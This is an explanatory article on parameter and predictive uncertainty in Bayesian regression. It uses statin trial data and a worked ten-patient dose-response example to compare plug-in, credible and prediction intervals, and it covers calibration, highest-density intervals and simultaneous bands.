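# Parameter uncertainty and predictive uncertainty in Bayesian regression, and their role in trusting safety-critical models

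## Uncertainty about a model and uncertainty about an outcome

Bayesian regression estimates how an outcome depends on one or more inputs and uses probability to measure what remains unknown. An analyst chooses a form for the relationship, such as a straight line, and uses data to estimate its parameters, which for a line are the numbers that set its position and slope. After the fit, some uncertainty remains about their exact values, which is called parameter uncertainty. Predictive uncertainty is uncertainty about the outcome for a case outside the data, such as a new patient, vehicle or loan. It combines parameter uncertainty with the scatter of individual cases around the average.

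A doctor can know the average effect of a statin, a drug prescribed to lower LDL cholesterol, to within a few percentage points and still have little idea how the next patient will respond. A regression of the change in LDL on the dose estimates the average response at each dose, and with enough patients that estimate becomes quite precise. In the meta-analysis *The lipid lowering efficacy of PCSK9 inhibitors alone vs. statins alone*, LDL fell by 53.6% on average in patients taking 20 mg of rosuvastatin, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so the true average probably lies between about 50% and 57%. Individual responses vary much more. The JUPITER trial gave the same dose to healthy participants, and according to the review article *A gut feeling of statin*, LDL fell by half or more in 46% of them, fell by less than half in 43%, and stayed level or rose in 11%. The review also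 cites pooled data on 32,258 patients from 37 trials, in which the standard deviation of individual responses ranged from 12.8 to 17.9 percentage points, depending on the drug and dose.

The average itself can be uncertain. For 40 mg of atorvastatin, another statin, the same meta-analysis estimates an average fall of 34.0% with a standard error of 12.3 percentage points, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 58%.

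### From prior to posterior to prediction

A regression model describes an average and a spread around it. *Simple Normal Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Bayes Rules!, builds one for a bike-sharing scheme in Washington, D.C. The average number of daily rides equals β₀ + β₁ × temperature, and the actual number scatters around that average in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The parameters are β₀, β₁ and σ, together written θ. The model makes three assumptions, any of which can be false: days are independent of one another after accounting for temperature, the average follows a straight line, and the scatter has the same bell shape and width at every temperature.

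What makes the regression Bayesian is the prior, a probability distribution over the parameters that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data. For the bikes, the textbook's prior puts ridership on a day of average temperature at around 5,000, and plausibly anywhere from 3,000 to 7,000. Each extra degree brings about 100 more rides, give or take 80. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a given set of parameter values; a line that runs far from most of the data points has a low likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

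p(θ|D) ∝ p(D|θ) p(θ)

Here D is the data, p(θ) the prior and p(D|θ) the likelihood. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Rescaling the product so that the probabilities add up to one gives the posterior distribution, p(θ|D). The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, describes the posterior as the "updated, post-study information" about the parameter. A wide posterior means that many lines remain plausible. As informative data accumulate, the posterior narrows and the prior matters less.

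The posterior concerns parameters, which nobody observes directly. To predict an outcome y* at a new input x*, the analyst needs a further step, which produces the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y*|x*,D) = ∫ p(y*|x*,θ) p(θ|D) dθ

The first term under the integral is the distribution of outcomes that the model would predict if θ were the true parameter values. The second is the posterior probability of those values. The integral averages the first over the second, so each possible line contributes to the prediction in proportion to its posterior probability. Computers usually approximate the integral with a plain average. The manual for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, describes the method in *Posterior prediction for regressions*, which is to draw many sets of parameter values from the posterior, work out the predicted distribution under each, and take the mean.

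A plug-in prediction is a common shortcut that treats the single best estimate of θ as exact. The prediction is too narrow because it ignores uncertainty about the parameters. This would matter little for 20 mg of rosuvastatin, but it would be a serious omission for 40 mg of atorvastatin, where the average is so poorly known.

### Three kinds of interval

Most readers see these distributions as intervals, and the same regression can yield intervals of very different widths. An interval for a coefficient is a range for one parameter, such as the number of extra rides per degree. An interval for the mean outcome is a range for the height of the line at a given input, such as average ridership over all 70-degree days or the average fall in LDL at 20 mg. Both express parameter uncertainty, and in a Bayesian analysis both are credible intervals, meaning that each contains a stated share of the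 posterior probability, often 95%. A prediction interval is a range for one new outcome, such as next Tuesday's ridership or the next patient's LDL, and comes from the posterior predictive distribution.

If the model has the right form, the credible intervals shrink toward zero width as data accumulate, but the prediction interval shrinks only to the width of the scatter. For rosuvastatin, the 95% interval for the average is about 7 points wide. If individual responses followed a bell curve with the standard deviations above, a 95% prediction interval would be 50 to 70 points wide.

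The interval for the rosuvastatin average is a confidence interval, because it is based on a standard error and no prior. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the fixed, unknown parameter in 95% of repeated datasets. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the parameter, given the observed dataset, the prior and the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) explains that the two kinds of interval come to coincide in large samples if the model is well specified, but can differ in small ones, particularly under an informative prior.

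A more serious confusion is to read an interval for the average as though it described individuals, and experts are prone to it. Zhang, Heck and colleagues, in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, ran three preregistered randomized experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants saw the same findings with only the precision of the estimate, only the variability of individual outcomes, or both. Showing only the precision, which is the usual practice in scientific publishing, led participants to significantly overestimate treatment effects. Showing both led to more accurate judgments. In earlier experiments, reported in *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), people who saw 95% confidence intervals were willing to pay more for a treatment than people who saw 95% prediction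 intervals.

### Noise and epistemic uncertainty

Noise, which much of the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty, is the scatter that would remain if the parameters were known exactly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more knowledge could in principle reduce it. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the two terms from earlier work on modeling into machine learning. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) that the distinction has become more pressing in machine learning because of practical applications and their safety requirements. Researchers disagree about how clearly the two can be separated, since a richer model may explain some of what a simpler one treats as noise.

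Parameter uncertainty is only one part of epistemic uncertainty. The terms are easy to confuse because machine-learning researchers usually use "epistemic" to mean doubt about a model's parameters, while physicists also include doubt about the underlying physics, as *Machine Learning* (2025) points out. Haußmann and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into four parts. Limited data leave the parameters uncertain. Training may give a different result each time it runs, which is more of a problem for neural networks than for simple regressions. The model may have the wrong form. Users may also apply the model to cases unlike its training data, which is called distribution shift.

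A posterior over the parameters of a straight line represents the uncertainty that comes from limited data. It cannot represent the possibility that the true relationship is a curve, because the model includes only straight lines. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) makes this criticism of the popular methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, which it calls "fundamentally incomplete". These methods measure how much predictions vary across plausible parameter values, so they miss any error that all of those values share. The paper concludes that such estimates are fit for safety-critical decisions only when users fully understand what the estimates leave out. It is a position paper, but this part of its argument needs little experimental support because it follows from what a posterior is. Allowing for curves as well as lines helps, but some other form will always lie outside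 the set.

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) defines a model as misspecified, or wrong in form, when no value of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. As data accumulate, the posterior still narrows around the parameter values that bring the model closest to the truth, so the analyst becomes more certain of those values even though the model is still wrong. Collecting more data generally does not fix the problem. Even in large samples, credible intervals are no longer confidence sets, so a nominal 95% interval may contain its target much more or less often than 95% of the time.

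The statin figures seem to contain an example. Under a bell curve centered on the 53.6% average fall, with the largest of the standard deviations above, 17.9 points, about one patient in 700 would see no fall in LDL. In JUPITER, about one in nine saw none. The trials enrolled different people, so the comparison is rough, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A likelier explanation is that some participants were not taking their tablets. *Low-Density Lipoprotein Cholesterol Increases Significantly During Brief Discontinuation of Atorvastatin* notes that researchers have proposed poor adherence as a major cause of inadequate response. A single bell curve cannot represent a separate group of non-takers, however many patients the analyst adds.

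### Coverage and calibration

Others can check a model's published prediction intervals against observed outcomes. Coverage is the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value, and the nominal level is the intended share. If a model issues 95% prediction intervals for 1,000 new patients, about 950 of the outcomes should fall inside their intervals. If only 850 do, the model is overconfident and its intervals are too narrow. If 990 do, the intervals are wider than they need to be.

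Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each of 500 patients a 20% chance of a poor response, about 100 should respond poorly. Calibration concerns the model's probabilities across the whole range, whereas coverage concerns intervals at one chosen level. Haußmann and colleagues caution that a model can pass at one level and fail at another. For example, its 95% intervals might have the right coverage while its 50% intervals are far too narrow.

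Outside simulations, these checks work only for outcomes, because we can eventually measure the next patient's LDL but can never observe a parameter such as the true slope of the line. This is a strong practical reason to judge a model by its predictions. Passing the check does not prove the model right, because a misspecified model can have correct coverage. A pass on patients from one hospital is also weak evidence about patients from another.

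### What more data can cure

When a wrong prediction can injure someone, the right remedy depends on the source of the uncertainty. At 40 mg of atorvastatin the average response is uncertain, and a larger trial would settle it. At 20 mg of rosuvastatin, a sponsor could enroll a million more patients and remove the 1.7-point standard error entirely, but this would narrow the range for the next patient by less than 1%. That patient is better protected by a blood test after some weeks of treatment, or by a treatment plan that allows for a poor response. A new input that explained part of the scatter would also help, but such inputs are hard to find. Most of the variation in LDL between patients, and within the same patient over time, remains unexplained, according to *Low-Density Lipoprotein Cholesterol Increases Significantly During Brief Discontinuation of Atorvastatin*. In one trial at a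 fixed dose of atorvastatin, concentrations of the drug's metabolites accounted for only 14% of the variation in response. A team that mistakes noise for parameter uncertainty will spend money on data that cannot make the next prediction much safer. A team that makes the opposite mistake will accept as unavoidable a risk that a larger study would have reduced. If the model has the wrong form, more data of the same kind will only narrow the intervals around a wrong answer.

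## Computing both uncertainties for a linear regression

A straight-line regression with bell-shaped noise is one of the few models in which both uncertainties have exact formulas. A small invented trial shows how they work. Ten patients each take a different dose of a drug, from 1 to 10 units, and the analyst records each patient's response in points. Suppose earlier studies have established the noise: at any given dose, responses scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 2 points. The fitted line is

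average response = 20 + 3(x − 5.5)

where x is the dose. The line passes through 20 points at dose 5.5, the middle of the tested range, and climbs 3 points with each extra unit. The analyst has to predict the response of a new patient at dose 5.5, and of another at dose 20, which is twice the highest dose in the trial.

### From the data to the posterior

Write the line as a + b(x − 5.5), so that a is its height at dose 5.5 and b is its slope. Stack the two parameters in a vector w. Each patient contributes a row of inputs, (1, x − 5.5), and the ten rows form a matrix X. If y holds the ten responses and σ is the noise standard deviation, the likelihood is

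p(y|w) ∝ exp[−(y − Xw)ᵀ(y − Xw) / 2σ²]

The product in the exponent is the sum of squared gaps between the responses and the line. A flat prior gives every line equal weight before the data arrive, so the posterior is proportional to the likelihood alone. Its exponent is quadratic in w, which makes the posterior a Gaussian, the bell curve in two dimensions, with its peak at the ordinary least-squares fit. To find its spread, multiply out the squares. The part that is quadratic in w is wᵀXᵀXw / 2σ². A Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ has wᵀΣ⁻¹w / 2 in the same position, so Σ⁻¹ must equal XᵀX/σ², and therefore

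Σ = σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹

In the trial, XᵀX is a diagonal matrix with entries 10, the number of patients, and 82.5, the sum of the squared distances of their doses from 5.5. The variance of a, the height of the line at dose 5.5, is 4/10 = 0.4, so its standard deviation is 0.63 points. The variance of b, the slope, is 4/82.5 = 0.048, so its standard deviation is 0.22 points per unit of dose.

A Gaussian prior adds one term to the formula for the parameter covariance. *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* (Gezerlis and Williams, 2022) gives the general formula, which for constant noise reduces to Σ = (XᵀX/σ² + Σ₀⁻¹)⁻¹, where Σ₀ is the prior covariance. Inverse variances measure how much is known, so the formula adds the information in the prior to the information in the data. A vague prior therefore changes little. For example, a prior slope of 2, give or take 1, would give a posterior slope of 2.95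 instead of 3.

An overconfident prior can pull estimates away from the data and make their intervals too narrow. If the analyst had expected a slope of 2, give or take only 0.1, the posterior slope would drop to 2.17, and the 95% interval for the average response at dose 20 would run from about 49 to 54 points. Under the flat prior, the interval is more than twice as wide and centered at 63.5. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) reports the same effect in predictions from the spectra of stars, where a strong prior constrained the coefficients too tightly and made the intervals too narrow.

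### From the posterior to a prediction

The average response at a new dose is x*ᵀw, where x* = (1, dose − 5.5). This is a weighted sum of two Gaussian quantities, so it is Gaussian too, and its variance is

variance of the mean = x*ᵀΣx*

For a straight line this works out to σ²[1/n + (x* − x̄)²/S], where x* is now just the new dose, n is the number of patients, x̄ is the average dose and S is the 82.5 from before. The first term comes from uncertainty about the height of the line. The second comes from uncertainty about its slope, and grows with the square of the new dose's distance from the average.

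A new patient's response is the average plus noise. The noise in a future response is independent of anything the ten patients revealed about the line, so the two variances add:

predictive variance = x*ᵀΣx* + σ²

The University of Edinburgh's machine-learning course notes, *Bayesian inference and prediction*, derive the result this way to avoid integrating over w, which gives the same answer but takes much more algebra. The sum is a simple case of the law of total variance, which also covers models without Gaussian noise.

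At dose 5.5, the variance of the mean is 0.4 and the predictive variance is 4.4. At dose 20, they are 10.6 and 14.6. The half-width of each 95% interval is 1.96 times the standard deviation. The table also shows a larger trial with 100 patients at each dose and the same fitted line.

| Dose | Patients per dose | Predicted response | 95% half-width for the mean | 95% half-width for a new patient | Share of predictive variance from parameters |
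|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 1 | 20 | 1.24 | 4.11 | 9% |
| 20 | 1 | 63.5 | 6.38 | 7.49 | 73% |
| 5.5 | 100 | 20 | 0.12 | 3.92 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 100 | 63.5 | 0.64 | 3.97 | 3% |

A hundredfold increase in data makes both intervals for the mean ten times narrower. It barely narrows the interval for a new patient at dose 5.5, as with the next patient on rosuvastatin. At dose 20, the half-width of the interval for a new patient falls from 7.49 to 3.97, close to the minimum of 3.92 set by the noise. So even within a single model, whether it is worth recruiting more patients depends on the dose the next patient will receive.

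The uncertainty depends on the choice of doses as well as the number of patients. If the trial had put five patients on dose 1 and five on dose 10, S would have been 202.5 instead of 82.5, and the half-width for the mean at dose 20 would have been 4.18 instead of 6.38. But with only two doses, there would be no way to tell whether the response bends between them, and every figure in the table depends on the response being a straight line. That is a strong assumption at dose 20, because a curve could fit the ten patients about as well and predict something quite different.

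### The same answer by simulation

Most models have no such formulas. Simulation works for nearly all of them, provided the analyst can draw parameter values from the posterior. For a new case:

1. Draw one complete set of parameters from the posterior.
2. Compute the mean outcome that those parameters imply for the new case.
3. Draw one outcome from the noise distribution around that mean.
4. Repeat several thousand times, keeping the results of steps 2 and 3 in separate lists.

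The middle 95% of the first list is a credible interval for the mean, and the middle 95% of the second is a prediction interval, though there are other ways to choose which 95% to keep. For the patient at dose 20, one pass might draw a height of 20.7 and a slope of 2.8. The implied mean is 20.7 + 2.8 × 14.5 = 61.3, and adding a noise draw of −1.4 gives an outcome of 59.9. Each pass draws a new line and new noise.

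Simulation adds a small error. With 10,000 passes at dose 5.5, each end of the prediction interval will usually be within about 0.1 points of its exact value. With 1,000 passes, the error is about three times as large, which is still small compared with the interval's half-width of 4.11.

The same steps work for other models, and only the details change. If the relationship is a curve, step 2 evaluates the curve. If the outcome is yes or no, step 2 computes the probability of a yes, and step 3 randomly draws a yes or no using that probability. If the noise grows with the dose, step 3 uses the spread at the new dose.

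Step 3 is easy to omit by mistake because software offers both lists under similar names. In brms, an R package for Bayesian regression, `posterior_epred` returns draws of the mean and `posterior_predict` returns draws of outcomes. Draws of the mean have a smaller variance because they leave out the residual error, as brms' *Draws from the Expected Value of the Posterior Predictive Distribution* explains. For the related package rstanarm, *posterior_linpred.stanreg* recommends generally working with draws of outcomes and using the package's linear predictor function sparingly.

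Plots can mislead in the same way. Gezerlis and Williams note that textbooks often show a bundle of smooth lines and label them samples from the posterior predictive distribution. Each line actually comes from a single draw of the parameters, used at every input. Separate draws from the predictive distribution at each input would give a jagged trace.

### Drawing the parameters together

Step 1 requires a complete set of parameters because the parameters are usually correlated. Measuring dose from 5.5 avoided this correlation in the trial. Most software instead reports the intercept at dose zero, which here is 20 − 3 × 5.5 = 3.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1.37. This intercept and the slope have a correlation of −0.89. The data constrain the line to pass close to 20 points at dose 5.5, so a steeper line has a lower intercept at dose zero.

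Suppose an analyst draws the intercept from its own distribution and the slope from its own, as though they were unrelated. Many draws will then pair a high intercept with a steep slope and produce lines that miss the data altogether. At dose 5.5 the calculation is:

- **Independent draws:** 1.87 + 5.5² × 0.0485 = 3.33, a standard deviation of 1.83.
- **Joint draws:** 3.33 − 2 × 5.5 × 0.267 = 0.40, a standard deviation of 0.63.

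The 0.267 is the size of the negative covariance between intercept and slope. Ignoring it nearly triples the apparent uncertainty about the mean. At dose 20, the half-width for the mean would be 9.04 instead of 6.38. If the correlation were positive, ignoring the covariance would make the intervals too narrow, which is more dangerous.

A published table of coefficients and standard errors is not enough to reconstruct the uncertainty of a prediction, because it leaves out the correlations between the coefficients. The reader needs the full covariance matrix or the posterior draws. Centering the dose removes the correlation between intercept and slope, but in a regression with several inputs the slopes can still be correlated.

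### What a plug-in prediction costs

If we treat the fitted line as exact, the 95% interval is the prediction plus or minus 1.96 × 2 = 3.92 points at every dose. At dose 5.5, the correct predictive standard deviation is 2.10, so the interval extends 1.87 standard deviations each way and covers about 94% of outcomes. At dose 20, the standard deviation is 3.82, so the interval extends only 1.03 standard deviations each way and covers about 70% of patients' outcomes instead of the intended 95%.

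These percentages are the model's probabilities, but they are also the frequencies the analyst would see if the trial were repeated many times with new patients. The two do not always agree. *The predictive discrepancy* (Sweeting and Jewson, 2026) reviews the conditions under which they match exactly. The model must keep its form under operations such as shifting or rescaling the outcomes, and the analyst must use a particular prior that corresponds to those operations. For a straight line with known noise, that is the flat prior. In most other models with several parameters the match is only approximate, though the discrepancy is generally inversely proportional to the sample size.

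According to *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2020), coverage errors from plugging in estimates shrink at the same rate under standard conditions. In the trial, the shortfall at dose 5.5 is 1.2 percentage points with ten patients and about 0.01 with a thousand. At dose 20 it drops from 25 points to 0.3. The shortcut is harmless when data are plentiful and the new case resembles them. Even with a large sample, the shortfall remains larger for unusual cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

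Ignoring parameter uncertainty distorts probabilities most in the tails. A plug-in analyst would expect only one patient in 1,000 to have a response more than 6.2 points above the prediction. The true rate is 1.6 in 1,000 at dose 5.5 and 53 in 1,000 at dose 20. If a response that high were toxic, the analyst would understate the danger at dose 20 by a factor of more than fifty, even with the right model and an unbiased fit.

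Lazic and Williams (2021) give a milder example in *Quantifying sources of uncertainty in drug discovery predictions with probabilistic models*. They simulated a laboratory assay and a toxicity outcome for 100 compounds, kept every eighth compound to make a small dataset, and fitted a quadratic curve. Ignoring parameter uncertainty made the 95% prediction intervals about 7% narrower, which is hard to see on a plot. But for one compound in the middle of the range, the chance of crossing the safety threshold was 5.9% with parameter uncertainty and 4.3% without it. A project team with a 5% limit would stop the compound only if it included parameter uncertainty.

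Some examples from weather risk show larger effects of parameter uncertainty. In *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025) simulated the usual practice of fitting an extreme-value distribution, a standard model for annual maxima, to 50 years of data and plugging in the estimates. The level estimated to be exceeded once in 200 years was exceeded more often than once in 100 years. They also reanalyzed annual maximum temperatures at De Bilt in the Netherlands. A plug-in fit made the 2018 heatwave a once-in-90-years event in the climate of 2022, while allowing for parameter uncertainty within the same family of distributions reduced this to once in 34 years. Flood defenses or power grids designed to the plug-in figure will fail more often than planned.

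In the straight-line trial, plugging in changes only the width of the interval and leaves the best single guess the same. In models with a nonlinear output, it changes the best guess too. Logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, computes a log-odds from the inputs and converts it to a probability along an S-shaped curve. Because of the curve, the average of the probabilities differs from the probability at the average log-odds, as *Progression to the mean* (2026) explains in a comparison of clinical prediction models. Suppose the log-odds that a treatment is safe for a patient is 2, with a posterior standard deviation of 1. The plug-in probability of harm is 12%, but the average over the posterior is 16%.

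A plug-in prediction can be absurd when the sample is very small. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) describes a series of trials that all happen to fail, after which a plug-in model assigns future successes zero probability. The same can happen with a side effect that affects one patient in ten. About a third of ten-patient studies will have no cases, and the plug-in risk for the eleventh patient is then zero. With a flat prior on the rate, the Bayesian prediction is 1 in 12. Tian and colleagues trace the Bayesian predictive distribution for such yes-or-no outcomes to a memoir that Laplace wrote in 1774.

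### When the noise is also unknown

Analysts seldom know the noise level in advance, so they estimate it from the scatter of the data around the fitted line. Treating that estimate as exact is another form of plugging in. Suppose the ten patients yield an estimate of 2 points. Fitting the line in effect uses up two of the ten data points, which leaves only eight "degrees of freedom" for estimating the noise. Under the standard prior, which is flat in the line's parameters and proportional to 1/σ, the 95% credible interval for the noise standard deviation runs from about 1.4 to 3.8 points.

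Averaging the bell curve over all of those possible noise levels gives a different shape, the Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. Jewson and colleagues give its quantiles for a straight line. The 95% interval is the prediction plus or minus

t × s × √[1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)²/S]

where s is the estimated noise and t depends on the degrees of freedom. The terms after the 1 under the square root allow for uncertainty about the line, and t allows for uncertainty about the noise. With eight degrees of freedom t is 2.31, compared with 1.96 for a bell curve. The half-width at dose 5.5 grows from 4.11 to 4.84, and at dose 20 from 7.49 to 8.81. With 100 patients at each dose, t is back to 1.96.

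At dose 5.5, uncertainty about the noise widens the interval by 0.73 points, compared with only 0.19 for uncertainty about the line. An analyst who plugs in point estimates of both gets about 90% coverage at dose 5.5 and 67% at dose 20. Maximum likelihood, the most common way to obtain plug-in estimates, slightly lowers coverage, to about 87% at dose 5.5, because it divides the squared scatter by ten instead of eight and so tends to underestimate the noise.

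In the simulation, each draw in step 1 now includes a value for σ as well as the line, and step 3 uses that value. This change alone produces the heavier tails.

### Mistaking the average for the individual

Using the interval for the mean to predict individual patients' responses is a worse error than using a plug-in interval, because it leaves out the noise that a plug-in interval includes. At dose 5.5 the interval for the mean is 20 ± 1.24 and contains only about 45% of new patients' responses. More data make the error worse by narrowing the interval. With 100 patients at each dose, it is 20 ± 0.12 and contains about 5% of new responses.

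Suppose a response below 18 leaves a patient effectively untreated. At dose 5.5, the probability of exceeding 18 is 99.9% for the *average* response but 83% for the next patient's response. A summary that gives only the first number omits the roughly one-in-six chance that the dose will fail for the next patient.

In *Parameter-Centric Analysis Grossly Exaggerates Certainty*, Briggs argues that people build models to learn about things they can observe, so analysts should report uncertainty about observables. Reporting parameters alone, Briggs argues, makes researchers seem to know far more than they do. For example, under a simple model of the reigns of 263 popes, the 95% interval for the average reign is 0.69 years wide, while the interval for the next pope's reign is 11 years wide, about 16 times as wide. In an experiment on oats, the posterior probability that a small dose of nitrogen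 raises the average yield is 0.9998, but a new plot with the nitrogen has only about an 80% chance of outyielding one without it.

The drug trial shows the same pattern as the oats. The slope is more than 13 standard deviations above zero, so under the model a higher dose almost certainly raises the average response. But if one new patient takes dose 6 and another takes dose 5, the patient on the lower dose will respond more strongly about 15% of the time.

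Some of Briggs's figures are less persuasive. In an example on the stopping distances of 50 cars, the predictive interval is about 38 times as wide as the parameter interval. But the parameter is a slope in feet per mile per hour and the prediction is a distance in feet, so the ratio depends on the units used for speed. Briggs concedes in the same paper that such comparisons make sense only when both quantities are of the same kind. At a typical speed, the interval for one car's stopping distance is about 7 times as wide as the interval for the average stopping distance.

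Briggs also finds that the ratio grows roughly with the square root of the sample size. This is true near the middle of the data, where the trial's ratio rises from 3.3 with ten patients to 32 with a thousand. At dose 20, with ten patients, the ratio is only 1.2 because most of the uncertainty there is about the line itself. A regulator deciding whether a drug works on average needs the interval for the mean, which should be narrow after a large trial, so a large ratio is not in itself a mistake.

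Gezerlis and Williams take nearly the opposite position. They regard the noise term in the usual predictive formula as an ad hoc addition and reserve the word "prediction" for the height of the curve, as in ordinary least-squares fitting. This suits a physicist who wants to locate a theoretical curve and regards the noise as a defect of the instrument. In a drug trial, however, much of the noise is real variation between patients, which will also affect the next patient. Under their definition, the 95% "prediction" interval at dose 5.5 would be the one that misses more than half of all patients.

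Since researchers use the same word for both quantities, a published error bar should be labeled with the one it shows. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) criticizes many papers for leaving their error bars undefined, so that readers cannot tell whether the bars show noise, epistemic uncertainty or both. In the ten-patient trial, a reader who mistook one quantity for the other at dose 5.5 would misjudge the uncertainty by a factor of more than three.

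## Forming a credible interval from a posterior distribution

Many different ranges hold 95% of a posterior distribution, so an analyst who wants to report one needs a rule for choosing it. Suppose the software returns 10,000 draws of some quantity, such as a slope or the average response at a given dose. Two rules are standard:

1. **Equal-tailed interval.** Sort the draws, discard the lowest 250 and the highest 250, and report the smallest and largest that remain.
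2. **Highest-density interval.** Sort the draws and slide a window holding 9,500 consecutive draws along the list. Report the ends of the window where it is narrowest.

*Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) illustrates the second rule with a horizontal line that starts at the peak of the posterior curve and moves down. The line crosses the curve at two points, and when the area under the curve between them reaches 95%, those points are the ends of the interval. Every value inside the interval then has a higher probability density than any value outside it.

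The two rules give the same interval when the posterior is symmetric with one peak. In the ten-patient trial, both give an interval of 2.57 to 3.43 points per unit of dose for the slope. The choice of rule matters when the posterior is lopsided.

### Skewed posteriors

For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the equal-tailed 95% interval runs from 0.025 to 3.69, and the highest-density 95% interval runs from 0 to 3.00. The equal-tailed interval is 22% longer, yet it excludes the values closest to zero, where the density is highest.

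Liu, Gelman and Zheng (2013), in *Simulation-efficient shortest probability intervals*, discuss experiments in eight schools where the posterior for the variation between schools peaks at zero, yet an equal-tailed interval excludes zero. They prefer the highest-density interval for skewed posteriors and suspect that equal-tailed intervals became the norm mainly because they are easier to compute from draws.

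Safety data often have the same shape. In the earlier example of a ten-patient study with no side effects, a flat prior gives an equal-tailed interval for the risk of 0.2% to 28.5%, which excludes zero even though no patient had a side effect. The highest-density interval runs from 0 to 23.8%. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) explains that when there are no events, the posterior density falls steadily as the risk rises from zero, so the lower limit is zero and the excluded 5% is all in the upper tail.

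The posterior for the noise variance in the ten-dose trial is also skewed. With an estimate of 4, eight degrees of freedom and the standard prior, the equal-tailed interval is about 1.8 to 14.7, and the highest-density interval is about 1.3 to 11.8.

### Changing the scale

Most people find the standard deviation easier to interpret than the variance. The analyst can convert an equal-tailed interval for the variance into one for the standard deviation by taking square roots of its limits, which gives the earlier range of about 1.4 to 3.8 points. This works because the rule for choosing the limits depends only on the order of the draws, which taking square roots doesn't change.

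The highest-density rule depends on interval lengths, which change when we take square roots. The square roots of the variance limits are 1.13 and 3.44, but the shortest interval computed from draws of the standard deviation is 1.22 to 3.49. Taking logs can make a much larger difference. For the exponential draws, finding the shortest interval on the log scale and converting it back gives about 0.04 to 4.8 instead of 0 to 3.00. Regression software often works on a log or log-odds scale, so a highest-density interval needs a note saying which scale was used to compute it. *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions* (2021) describes alternatives that avoid this problem by choosing the region that minimizes expected loss, using a loss function that does not depend on the scale.

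### Posteriors with two peaks

A single interval of either type can mislead when a distribution has two peaks. Suppose half of the patients prescribed a drug take it and have responses of about 20 points, while the other half do not take it and have responses of about 0. The standard deviation is 2 in each group. The equal-tailed 95% prediction interval for a new patient is −3.3 to 23.3. A response of 10 is at the center of this interval, but only about one patient in 30,000 would have a response between 8 and 12.

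The values with the highest density form two separate ranges, −3.9 to 3.9 and 16.1 to 23.9. Their combined length is 15.7 points, compared with 26.6 for the single interval from −3.3 to 23.3. The sliding window returns that same single interval because it is limited to unbroken intervals. Plotting the draws before summarizing them would reveal the problem.

### Intervals for a whole line

Charts of a fitted regression usually show a shaded band around the line. If the analyst computed a 95% interval for the mean at each dose and joined the endpoints, the band is pointwise. The true mean at any one dose has a 95% probability of lying inside the band, but the probability that the whole line lies inside is lower, because the line would have to be inside at every dose.

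For a straight line with known noise, the exact figure is easy to find. Measure how far the true line is from the fitted one at each dose, in posterior standard deviations. The height and the slope each contribute an independent standard Gaussian error, z₁ and z₂, and the dose determines how the two combine. Over all possible doses, the largest gap is √(z₁² + z₂²), and

P(largest gap ≤ c) = 1 − exp(−c²/2)

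With the usual multiplier of 1.96, the probability that the whole regression line lies inside the band is only 85%. Raising it to 95% requires a multiplier of 2.45, which gives a simultaneous band. The half-width then grows from 1.24 to 1.55 points at dose 5.5, and from 6.38 to 7.97 at dose 20. If only doses from 1 to 10 matter, a multiplier of 2.41 is enough.

A curve is more likely than a straight line to leave a pointwise band somewhere. In simulations reported in *Bayesian Simultaneous Credible Bands for Polynomial Regression* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a pointwise 95% band held an entire quadratic curve with a probability of about 81%, and an entire cubic with about 75%. The paper's method for finding the multiplier that raises this probability to 95% works with any posterior draws. It computes each drawn curve's largest standardized gap from the average curve over the dose range,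 then takes the 95th percentile of those gaps as the multiplier.

A pointwise interval is appropriate when a doctor already knows the dose, but a team searching the curve for a suitable dose needs the simultaneous band. Software may draw pointwise intervals by default. For example, the R package *dsp* (2026), for time series, plots pointwise intervals and provides a separate function for simultaneous bands.

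A wider band does not always lead to a more cautious decision. Yang and colleagues reanalyzed a trial in which 100 patients received a placebo or one of four doses, scaled so that the highest was 1. They looked for the lowest dose at which the band's lower limit exceeded the placebo response and its upper limit exceeded that response by a clinically relevant margin. The pointwise band gave a dose of 0.143. The wider simultaneous Bayesian bands gave 0.106 to 0.109, because their higher upper limits met the margin at a lower dose. The lower dose reduces the risk of toxicity but increases the risk that the drug will not work.

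### Simulation error in the limits

The earlier figures for simulation error assumed independent draws. Most software generates draws by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the parameter values that stays mostly where the posterior is high. Consecutive draws tend to be similar, so 10,000 of them may provide only as much information as a few hundred independent ones. This equivalent number of independent draws is called the effective sample size. It differs between quantities and is often lower for the tails, where the interval's limits lie, than for the mean.

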